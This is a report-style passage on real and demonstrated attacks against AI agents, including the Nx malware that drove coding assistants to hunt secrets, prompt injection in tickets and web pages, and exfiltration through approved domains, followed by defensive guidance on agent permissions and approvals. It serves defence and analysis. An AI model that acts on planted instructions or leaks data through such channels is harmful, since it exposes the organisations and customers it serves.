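The theft also shows that short-lived access tokens, even ones that last five minutes, give little protection if a thief can keep renewing them. The thieves had stolen Drift's refresh tokens, which let a program obtain a new access token when the old one expires. If they had these tokens by the end of June, they could still use them more than five weeks later.

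### The Nx compromise

On 26 August, six days after Drift's tokens stopped working, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software. Developers download Nx millions of times a week, according to Snyk. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, summarising the official advisory, reports that a flaw in an automated workflow in Nx's GitHub repository let the attacker extract a token for publishing to npm, the public registry that distributes the packages. The attacker published directly to npm, so Nx's public source code did not change. In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) found that the malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours.

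The Japanese technology news site @IT described the next steps in its report on a July 2026 analysis by the security company Kaspersky. When a developer installed one of these versions, a script checked her machine for three AI coding tools: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q CLI. If the script found one, it prompted the tool to look for cryptocurrency wallets, API keys and configuration files that often contain secrets. It ran the tool with approval requests turned off, so the developer had no chance to refuse. The results went to public GitHub repositories that the attacker had created.

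Kaspersky reported that some of the tools refused the task as unethical, and that the malware's author had to adjust his code to wait for slow ones. A model would refuse only if it recognised the request itself as harmful. The script gave its instructions directly, as the developer would have, so training a model to distrust text from documents and tickets would not have led it to treat them as an outsider's.

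In this attack, the attacker used the AI tools the way older living-off-the-land attacks use PowerShell. But the package was malware that the attacker brought in, and it also collected tokens and other secrets on its own. The published totals don't separate what the AI tools found from what the package collected, so the tools' contribution to the theft is unknown.

The totals also vary. Hive Pro, a security company, reported more than 20,000 stolen files, over 1,700 affected users and at least 6,700 private repositories. It said the attacker used compromised GitHub accounts to make private repositories public. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a post on the personal blog lf32.vercel.app, gives 2,180 accounts, 7,200 repositories and 2,349 working credentials. Kaspersky put the losses at thousands of secrets from hundreds of organisations.

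Nx's maintainers published an advisory, the malicious versions were removed from npm, and Snyk told anyone who had installed one to replace their credentials immediately. Not everyone did, and three weeks later attackers used stolen tokens that still worked to spread Shai-Hulud, a worm that copied itself from one npm project to another. Datadog Security Labs reports that the same group was probably behind both attacks. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke every Drift token at once because they controlled the connection, but after the Nx theft each victim had to find and replace their own credentials.

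### CrowdStrike's 90 organisations

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025 by injecting malicious prompts. This figure probably refers to the Nx compromise rather than to a series of separate attacks on companies' assistants. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives the same number in its account of Nx, saying that staff responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. The report's chapter on AI gives no comparable figure for any other incident. Adding CrowdStrike's 90 to the published Nx totals may therefore count the same victims twice. The figure may also overstate how many organisations had their AI tools exploited, because a system could run the code without having an AI tool installed, or with one that refused the prompt.

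CrowdStrike describes another attack that involved integrations more directly. In the third quarter of 2025, an attacker published an imitation of an MCP server that connects agents to Postmark, an email service. The imitation forwarded users' emails to an address the attacker controlled. The attacker didn't have to manipulate the agents, because users had connected them to the fake server and their emails already passed through it. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many victims there were.

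Criminals have also used prompt injection during thefts. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an article about a Mandiant report, says that in March 2026 Mandiant responded to break-ins linked to a group called TeamPCP. The group stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services. Its techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. This is stronger evidence than an instruction found on a web page, because real thefts took place, but the article doesn't establish that the injections worked or that the group needed them to get the data.

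CrowdStrike cited a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse an AI system that screened incoming mail, but said that prompt injection techniques in general had not yet shown "consistent effectiveness at scale".

### Planted instructions on the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The researchers searched for typical phrases and had the Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page. People then checked the results. Most matches from the phrase search alone were harmless material, such as articles about prompt injection.

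Many of the real instructions were pranks, advertisements or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data and others to delete the reader's files, but these attempts were crude. Google found no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025, but it found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025.

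Other publications have repeated that percentage, but Google gave no counts with it. The number could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also omits most social media and pages that require a login. Most of the demonstrated attacks on enterprise assistants began in a company's tickets, emails or internal documents, which no public archive could contain. The increase is reasonable evidence that more people are trying the technique, but poor evidence of how often a company's agents encounter it.

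Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, examines individual examples. One was meant to make an agent with payment access send $5,000 through PayPal, another to make an agent delete files, and a third to obtain an API key. Others are hard to take seriously, such as one that told the model to write a poem about corn and one that told it to credit the page's author and mention cows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also found several of them fairly innocuous. Even the API key payload may come from a hacking puzzle, since it refers to a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in such contests.

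Sewani presents all ten as evidence that attackers are actively using the technique, but he does not show that any agent obeyed. He also suspects organised tooling because the same templates appear on several sites, though people copying text from one another would produce the same repetition. Google mostly saw individual site owners experimenting or joking. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

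*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a clearer case of criminal intent, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. Hidden text on the page was meant to convince an AI ad reviewer that a compliance team had already approved the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad reviewer in actual use. It rates the severity of the hidden instructions it finds by the attacker's intent, because defenders can rarely see whether an attack succeeded.

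Planted instructions also turn up in the software that people connect to their agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and in 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. Ox found no flagged skills that ran code during installation. The percentages cover only flagged components, not all MCP servers and skills, but they suggest that a scanner that looks only for harmful code will miss a sizeable part of the problem.

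### Mandiant's authorised test

Companies also hire Mandiant to attack their systems. Help Net Security describes one assessment in which Mandiant targeted an internal AI assistant that managed code repositories and the pipelines that build and release software. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. This was true, but the assistant had no way to check. They gave it an access token for an external GitHub repository they controlled, and the assistant copied sensitive internal repositories to it.

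The company allowed connections to GitHub because its developers needed them. The rule covered the whole domain, so it allowed connections to the testers' GitHub account as well as the company's. EchoLeak and SearchLeak also got data out through approved domains, but both relied on a service that fetched URLs for anyone. In Mandiant's test, GitHub was working normally, storing code for an account holder with a valid token. To stop the transfer, the company would have had to limit which GitHub accounts the assistant could write to, or prevent it from using a token that someone supplied in conversation.

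Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026, edition of 9 March) describes other authorised tests. In one, a flaw in access controls let the testers save an instruction in another user's profile, and the AI agent then emailed them private data every time that user logged in. In another, they exploited a flaw in one of a chatbot's tools to obtain the API key that the agent used to look up service tickets. Mandiant doesn't report how many of its assessments had such results, but it tested systems that companies had built for their own use, so the findings are better evidence than demonstrations on accounts that researchers set up themselves.

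### Mostly theory, or already in use

Writers who disagree about how real the threat is are usually counting different events.

| Source | View | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SC Media, by an author at Sophos | "Still mostly theory", though no longer confined to laboratories | The best-known examples, most of them demonstrations, and the lack of a disaster on the scale of a whole enterprise |
| ITPro, on CrowdStrike's findings | Already a reality | AI tools at dozens of organisations, apparently the Nx compromise |
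| Unit 42 | "Actively weaponized" | Instructions on live websites, whether or not an agent obeyed |
| @IT, on Kaspersky's analysis | Attackers already direct companies' own agents, but few compromises through web instructions are confirmed | Nx, Agentjacking and the web studies |

SC Media is right that most examples are demonstrations, but it sets a high standard by looking for a catastrophe that everybody understands. A theft like the one that hit Drift's customers doesn't qualify because nobody manipulated an agent, even though companies lost their support records. By contrast, ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* relies on an incident that began with a malicious package, so it doesn't show that criminals can do what Cato did with a support ticket.

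Criminals have stolen data through agents' integrations and have given instructions to agents on developers' machines. None of these sources confirms a case in which a criminal's ticket, email or shared document made a company's agent hand over the company's data. However, companies can't reliably detect such an attack, so some may have gone unnoticed.

### Why an attack looks like ordinary work

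In the Jira attack, the server would record that a support engineer opened several tickets and replied to a customer, as he does all day. The request came from an application he had authorised, with a valid token, and the data left through the company's own portal. An investigator would find no malware and no failed login.

According to Kaspersky's analysis, as @IT reports it, existing security products have trouble detecting these attacks because they look for malicious files, known command patterns and suspicious chains of events. Searching many documents at once or opening a password store would normally raise an alarm, but a coding agent runs scripts, reads configuration files that contain secrets and installs software as part of its job. Attackers can also keep rewording their instructions, which makes them hard to search for. Sewani adds that the phrases most typical of an attack also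 appear in articles that warn about it, so a filter has to check whether the text is hidden and whether it addresses an AI system directly.

The usual remedy is to compare activity against a baseline of normal behavior, which works best for programs that repeat the same actions. A nightly backup reads the same folders at the same time, so a change stands out. An assistant's users ask different questions, and it may take different steps even when the question is the same. If a baseline is broad enough to include all of that activity, many attacks will also fall within it, but a narrow baseline will produce constant false alarms.

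In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that ITPro cites, 68% of respondents said they could not accurately distinguish an AI agent's activity from a person's. Zeki Turedi, a field chief technology officer at CrowdStrike, told ITPro that companies often manage agents' identities with systems that already handled human identities poorly.

The Drift theft was easier to investigate than a planted instruction would have been. Larsen and colleagues published the thieves' internet addresses and the names of their client programs, and told customers to look for both in their logs. They also advised checking for unusual activity by the account that connected Drift to Salesforce. The thieves had deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. A chat agent's account does fairly predictable work, so large exports from it should look odd. An agent that follows a planted instruction, however, uses its usual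 address, client program and token. Those clues would look normal, and only its choice of records and recipient could reveal the attack.

### Records that could reveal an attack

Mandiant advises security teams to ask developers for records that ordinary logs lack. One is the sequence of an agent's tool calls, because an agent that reads a database and immediately calls an outside service may be leaking data. Another is how much text the model takes in and produces, because a sudden change in the ratio between the two may indicate an injection. Turedi recommends combining records of identities, individual machines and applications. The table adds records that would have helped with the attacks described so far.

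| Record | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent, alongside the user it acted for | Whether the engineer or his agent posted the reply | Why the agent posted it |
| The program that started the agent, and its approval settings | Whether a person or an installation script gave the order, as in the Nx case | What the agent then found |
| The user's request and every item the agent read, with its author and version | Which outside text could have prompted an action | Which text did prompt it |
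| Each tool call with its arguments and any approval | Whether the agent opened records unrelated to the request | Whether an odd step was an attack or a poor plan |
| The account that received the data, as well as the domain | Whether internal code went to a stranger's GitHub account | Whether the user wanted to share it |

The agent should have its own credential to identify it. A request may also carry the client program's name, but the sender chooses that name and can copy someone else's. One of the client names that Google linked to the Drift thieves resembled that of Salesforce's own command-line tool. A thief who steals the agent's credential will look like the agent, so investigators also need the sender's network address.

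An alert on Mandiant's example of a suspicious sequence would fire on every help desk ticket, because an agent's normal work there is to read internal records and then reply to an outsider. A more useful rule would check whether the records the agent opened belong to the customer on the ticket, which requires knowing the tool calls' arguments as well as their order.

Connecting an action to the text that prompted it is harder still. Suppose an agent reads ten tickets and then emails a file to an address in one of them. An investigator can use the log to trace the address to that ticket, but the address may be legitimate, and an instruction planted in another ticket may have told the agent to use it. The investigator could replay the session, removing one suspect ticket at a time, to see whether the agent still sends the file. A single replay would prove little, because a model's output varies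 from run to run. AttriGuard makes a similar check before an action takes effect.

The instruction may also have arrived in an earlier session. SC Media recommends logging every change to an agent's long-term memory as a security event, because a planted instruction saved there can affect every later session. Detecting the attack in Mandiant's test would have required a similar record of changes to the user profile, since the harmful text was already there when the victim logged in.

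Companies would have to store copies of what their agents read, because an attacker could edit his ticket or take down a web page after the attack. Those copies would collect in one place the customer records and credentials that the attacker wanted. The Drift thieves searched support cases for such material, so a company that keeps these copies has to restrict access to them at least as tightly as to the original systems.

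## 2026: setting an agent's permissions in a working deployment

Good records help a company investigate an attack, but the agent's permissions determine how much an attacker can take or change before anyone notices. CaMeL, Progent and Meta's Rule of Two build limits into the agent's design, but a company that buys a finished agent usually has to work with the accounts, tokens, connectors and switches that its vendors provide.

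At a hypothetical support desk, an engineer asks an agent to read a new ticket, suggest an answer and set a priority. She can open 22,000 records: 500 tickets in each of 40 projects, plus 2,000 pages of the company's wiki. The new ticket comes from a stranger and may contain a planted instruction.

### From 22,000 records to four

| What the agent may read | Records | What a planted instruction in the ticket could expose |
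|---|---|---|
| Everything the engineer can read | 22,000 | Any customer's tickets and the company's internal documents |
| The queue in which the ticket arrived | 500 | The other 499 tickets in the queue |
| The ticket and three published help articles | 4 | Nothing that the sender couldn't already read |

Limiting the agent to one queue cuts off its access to about 98% of the records. The attacker can no longer reach the wiki or the other 39 projects. But Cato's attack on Jira took data from other support tickets, and this limit would have reduced that loss without preventing it.

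The agent needs only the ticket and a few help articles. A developer can enforce that limit even if the ticketing system can't restrict access to a single ticket. Ordinary software fetches the ticket, searches the published help articles and gives the model the three best matches. The model has no search tool, so an attacker who plants an instruction can't get it to open another customer's ticket. The attacker's wording may influence which articles the search finds, but they are all public. The drawback is that the agent can't look up how a colleague solved the same problem last month, which may be the most useful thing it could do.

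More generally, an agent's access should be no wider than its user's and no wider than the task requires:

agent's access = what the user may read ∩ what the task needs

Limiting the agent to the user's own permissions stops a colleague from using it to read files she couldn't open herself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot without this limit, which can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. If the agent is also limited to the access its task needs, a stranger can't use the rest of the engineer's access through text the agent reads.

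### What remains when the agent can't reply

The company can also remove the agent's right to post replies that the customer can see. The agent then leaves its draft in an internal note, and the engineer decides whether to send it. This closes the route by which data left in Cato's demonstration, but a planted instruction can still affect the engineer's work in several ways:

- The summary may be false. It could say that the sender has already passed an identity check.
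- The priority may be wrong. An attacker who has his own trivial ticket marked urgent delays somebody else's real emergency.
- The draft may mislead the engineer. It could recommend switching off two-factor login for an account that the sender wants to take over.

The last of these is the most dangerous, because the engineer still has all her permissions and could make the change herself. Tighter settings for the agent don't help. The company could show her the original ticket beside the summary and take the result of the identity check from its own records. It could also have the agent suggest a priority instead of setting one.

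The number of records an agent can read is also a poor measure of how sensitive they are. Suppose a genuine customer pastes a database password into a ticket, along with an error log from his website. The log contains an instruction that an attacker submitted to the website, as in the Agentjacking attack on Sentry. The agent can read only four of the 22,000 records, but one of them contains both the password and the attacker's instruction. If the agent's answer can load an image from any web address, the attacker can receive the password as part of that address.

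A fixed list of approved outside destinations would block that image, however the attacker worded the instruction. This agent needs to contact only the ticketing system and the company that runs the model, so the list can be short. The browser that displays the answer needs the same limit. As EchoLeak and Mandiant's GitHub test showed, an approved site is safe only if it won't forward data elsewhere or store it in a stranger's account. The list also doesn't protect against a false summary, because the summary never leaves the company.

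### Identity, tokens and connectors

An agent that works through the engineer's own login is indistinguishable from her in the ticketing system. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this practice. @IT reports NIST's warning that shared credentials make it hard to establish who carried out an operation, which can cause legal trouble with financial transactions or medical records. If the agent has a separate identity, the company can restrict it or switch it off without locking the engineer out. A separate identity doesn't stop the agent from obeying a planted instruction, though, because the agent is still using its own valid identity when it does so. The agent's requests must also identify the person it is acting for, so that the ticketing system can apply her limits too.

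Short-lived tokens limit what thieves can do, unless they can renew the tokens, as the Drift thieves could. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. According to @IT, NIST also points to DPoP, which ties a token to a cryptographic key and so makes a stolen token harder to use. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens. None of these measures hinders a planted instruction, because the agent acts on it while holding its own valid token.

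The company should grant read and write access separately. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, published by WunderGraph, a maker of software for connecting programs, describes an agent that needs one scope to look up employees and another to update their records. The support agent needs to read the ticket, add an internal note and suggest a priority, but not to close or delete tickets or write to customers. Removing write tools prevents those actions but may leave a way to send data out, such as Rovo's tool for opening web addresses.

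Unused connectors are the easiest permissions to remove because nobody relies on them. The engineer may have linked the agent to SharePoint and her email months ago for a different task. The RovoBlast technique worked on data behind such connectors. New ones are easy to add. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory and describes a feature that lets administrators set up connectors for the whole organisation through the system that manages staff logins. Central control makes it easier to find and remove old connectors, but one mistaken approval by an administrator can affect everyone. Removing connectors doesn't affect tools built into the agent, such as those Zenity used in Cursor.

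### What NVIDIA's testers found

Some companies leave out much more basic limits. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most took requests through chat. When the team exploited an agent, it usually found the same four failures.

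| Failure | What it allowed | What NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who could use the agent | Anyone authorised on the internal network could use credentials that belonged to one person | Name the people who may use each agent, and match its permissions to those of the person asking |
| Tools that could run any code | Testers could run their own programs where the agent ran | Avoid command-line tools; if the agent needs one, allow only a few commands and isolate it |
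| No limits on outgoing connections | Testers could send data out or control the agent's environment directly | Block every connection except those the task requires |
| Secrets stored in readable form | Testers could collect passwords and tokens | Keep secrets in a separate manager, and revoke each task's token when the task ends |

A list of permitted commands protects less than it appears to, because some commands that coding agents routinely use, such as those that install a package or run a program's tests, also run whatever code the package or tests contain. NVIDIA found that a second model reviewing these commands tends to approve them because they look like normal development. NVIDIA therefore treats the ability to run arbitrary code as the greatest risk in an agent that outsiders can influence. It also advises letting the agent write files only in a workspace from which nothing can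 run, since another program might later execute a file the agent changed.

Limits on outgoing connections made the testers' work slower and less reliable but did not stop them. They had to do everything through the agent, get past filters on its output and start again when it refused. They still got several agents to reveal secrets by steering the conversation gradually, using the chat itself as the exfiltration channel. This method suits an attacker who can talk to the agent, such as a dishonest employee, but not a stranger who only files a ticket and can't read the chat.

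Developers often keep secrets in environment variables, settings that a program reads from memory when it starts. This is reasonable if only the company's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands in the same environment can print the secrets. *Authorization* (2026), the current access rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tells MCP servers running on the user's machine to take their credentials from the environment. A developer who follows that rule should therefore keep the server's environment separate from any place where the agent can run commands.

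The support agent doesn't need to run commands, and the software that makes its tool calls can add the token without showing it to the model. A planted instruction can't make the model reveal a token it has never seen, but it can still make the model use the tool that the token gives access to. The agent therefore needs narrow permissions even when its secrets are hidden.

These findings come from agents the team exploited, so they don't show how common the failures are among agents in general. However, the team tested many different agents, and the recommendations don't depend on recognising an attack. The team found that both instructions to avoid dangerous behaviour and second models that judge a model's actions were as unreliable as the models themselves.

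### What the 2026 guidance asks for

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote it with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA. The six agencies recommend that organisations give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. They also recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and forbid agents to change their own privileges.

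In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation's support-desk agent sorts tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent relies on old authorisation decisions, can use account functions that should need a fresh check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore want software outside the agent to verify its identity and permissions for each request. If the engineer on the hypothetical support desk lost access to a project halfway through the day, her agent should lose it at the same moment.

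The guidance's broadest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out many of the deployments that vendors sell, including an agent on a support desk where customers paste passwords into tickets. The guidance is advisory and imposes no penalty on companies that ignore it.

NIST has so far produced questions and principles. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The responses helped to shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026)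 published with three co-authors on 27 October.

Under these principles, every agent has an identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, people step in for high-stakes actions, and the agent can't alter the record of what it did. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do. That separation protects the support desk when the model follows a planted instruction. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, so a company can't yet comply just by buying a product.

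NIST may follow with more detailed controls. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is adapting the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. (A September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The project's page, as updated on 20 October, still listed the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposed. The draft outline available for download covered predictive AI.

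OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, has published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. The list does not set rules. One entry is tool misuse, for which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice agent tricked into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. Another is identity and privilege abuse. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes two ways this happens without a stolen password. A powerful agent can hand all its access to a helper with a small job, or an agent can remember credentials that a later session misuses.

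OWASP also introduces "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This adds to least privilege. If the support agent had permission to change priorities but had to ask the engineer each time, it would have the same privileges as an agent that acts alone, but less agency.

The MCP authorisation rules come closest to a technical requirement, although a developer can follow the protocol without using them. Where a remote server does use them, each request must carry a token, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server. It must not accept or pass on any other token. An attacker who steals the support agent's token for the wiki therefore can't use it on the ticketing system. The rules only recommend that a server tell the agent's software which scopes an operation needs,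 and that the software request only those.

### Coarse scopes and open-ended tasks

A company can grant only the permissions that a platform offers. When customers complained, Atlassian's MCP server lacked the support desk's most useful setting, which lets the agent write internal notes but not public replies. Without it, a company would have to remove all the agent's commenting rights and have it show drafts to the engineer in a chat window. WunderGraph's scopes are finer, but they control access to tools rather than to individual records. An agent with the scope to look up employees can presumably look up all of them, unless the server applies a further rule.

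MCP's own procedure can also give an agent more access than it needs. If a server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's security guide justifies this on the grounds that general-purpose software "typically" lacks the knowledge to choose, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the same guide describes an attack that begins with a server publishing every scope it has and a client requesting them all. This justification therefore depends on the server's developer keeping the list short. A user shown a long list of technical names is unlikely to know which ones to refuse, even if the consent screen lets her refuse them individually.

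Narrow permissions are also hard to set in advance when nobody knows what a ticket will require. A customer who asks why a payment failed may need someone to look at an invoice, which isn't among the agent's four records. MCP has a procedure for this, called step-up authorisation:

1. The agent tries to open the invoice with its current token.
2. The server refuses and names the scope that would be sufficient.
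3. The agent's software requests a new token with the larger set of scopes, and the user may have to approve it.
4. The software tries the operation again.

This lets the agent start with few permissions. But when WunderGraph's developers implemented the procedure, they found that it was not yet the solved problem they had assumed. An attacker's planted instruction can also trigger the procedure, because the server refuses the resulting request in the same way as a legitimate one. The engineer then needs to know which invoice the agent wants and whether it belongs to the customer on the ticket. She can find this out reliably from the ticketing system, whereas the model's explanation may come from the attacker.

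### Permissions that grow

When the agent's software requests a new token in the step-up procedure, it combines the new scopes with those it requested before. If S₀ is the first set and S₁ to Sₙ are the sets that later operations require, the agent ends up with

S₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

The procedure has no step that removes a scope. Suppose the support agent starts the day with permission to read tickets, then gains permission to read invoices for a billing question and to issue refunds for a complaint. A stranger then submits a ticket containing a planted instruction. If the software is still using the combined permissions, the agent can read invoices and issue refunds when it encounters the instruction, although the new ticket requires only permission to read tickets.

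MCP keeps old scopes because the software might otherwise lose a permission it still needs and have to ask the user again. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that agents' tasks can run for a long time, span several systems and need more privileges as new information arrives. The six agencies, by contrast, recommend revoking the extra rights immediately once part of a task is finished. The two approaches are compatible if the developer treats each ticket as a separate task. The agent can gather scopes while it works on the complaint, then discard its token and start the next ticket with permission only to read tickets. MCP's security guide advises servers to accept tokens with reduced scopes, which helps with this.

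An agent can also act on a permission hours after the user granted it. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), by a company that sells login software, describes an agent that deletes a live database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and its scope is sufficient, so the server carries out the request. MCP has a standard way for a server to require another scope, but WorkOS found no standard way for it to require a person to confirm they are still there. A server's developer can build such a check, but can't rely on every agent's software to support it.

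### The limits of human approval

Requiring approval can stop an action that every other setting allows, such as a reply that contains another customer's details. The joint guidance recommends approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or opening connections to outside networks. It also recommends that designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the model decided, a planted instruction could cause it to skip approval.

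The difficulty with requiring approval is the volume of requests. Suppose the engineer handles 60 tickets a day and the agent takes five actions on each. If every action needs approval, she gets 300 requests, which take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. If only the reply to the customer needs approval, she gets 60 requests, which take ten minutes. Limiting approval to replies gives her a better chance of reading what she approves, and it covers the one action that sends data outside.

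@IT reports that NIST compares the problem to login-prompt fatigue, in which people who receive too many prompts start to accept them automatically. NIST adds that heavy reliance on approval may weaken accountability. The record will show that the engineer approved the reply, even if she learned almost nothing from the thirtieth request of the morning. Invariant Labs and Supabase expected that people who use coding agents would also start accepting requests automatically. These are judgements, not measured rates of careless approval.

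Approving a plan in advance could reduce the number of requests. According to @IT, NIST describes a "flight plan" of actions a person has already approved. For the support desk, the plan might allow the agent to read this ticket and three articles, write one internal note and suggest a priority. Software would stop anything else or ask the engineer about it, so each request she saw would concern something unusual. But checking actions against the plan can't detect a false statement in a permitted note.

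The content of an approval request matters as much as its frequency. A box that reads "Post reply?" gives the engineer no basis for a decision. She needs to see the exact text, the recipient and a list of the records that the agent used. Even then, she may miss one confidential line in a long technical answer, and she can't see characters that the screen doesn't display, like those in Rehberger's attack on Copilot. Software can find hidden characters more reliably. Checking the records behind the reply, as CaMeL does, would also help her catch the confidential line.

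### Who can fix which problem

The joint guidance directs its design advice mainly to developers, its advice on building agents to developers and vendors, and its advice on deploying and running them to vendors and operators, who include customers. Under this guidance, customers therefore do much of the work of limiting privileges, but they depend on choices that others have made. The table divides this work for the support desk, using "platform" to mean the company that runs the ticketing system.

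| Problem | Platform | Agent developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse scopes | Separate internal notes from public replies; offer access by queue or ticket | Give the model only the tools and records that the task requires | Withhold a scope that covers too much, even if the agent loses a function |
| Tasks unknown in advance | Name the exact scope when refusing a request | Start with little access and ask for more when necessary | Decide which kinds of task may gain access, and who approves it |
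| Permissions that grow | Issue short-lived tokens and accept narrower ones | Start each ticket with a new token | Review connectors and remove those that nobody uses |
| Approval fatigue | Hold replies as drafts until a person releases them | Show the exact text, recipient and source records | Require approval only for consequential writes, and allow staff time to read |
| Open exfiltration channels | Prevent approved services from forwarding data | Stop answers from loading outside images | Keep the list of destinations short and test it |

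The platform is in the best position to fix coarse scopes, because only it can narrow the token itself, and one change helps every customer and every agent that connects to it. A developer can work around coarse scopes, as with the software that fetches the ticket and three articles, but the token behind that software may still give anyone who steals it access to all 22,000 records.

The developer has the most control over how an agent's permissions grow and what the engineer sees before she approves a reply. A customer can't fix either through a contract or a settings page if the product lacks the necessary controls. Customers do control which agents they connect, which staff may use them and what kinds of tickets the agents receive. If the platform already supports access by project, they can also keep the most sensitive tickets in a queue that no agent can open.

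Organisations can also choose not to use an agent for part of the work. The six agencies advise them to consider alternatives that may carry less risk for repetitive tasks. On the support desk, a fixed rule could set each ticket's priority from the customer's contract and the company's record of current outages. The rule would be less flexible than a language model, but nothing a stranger wrote in the ticket could change the priority.
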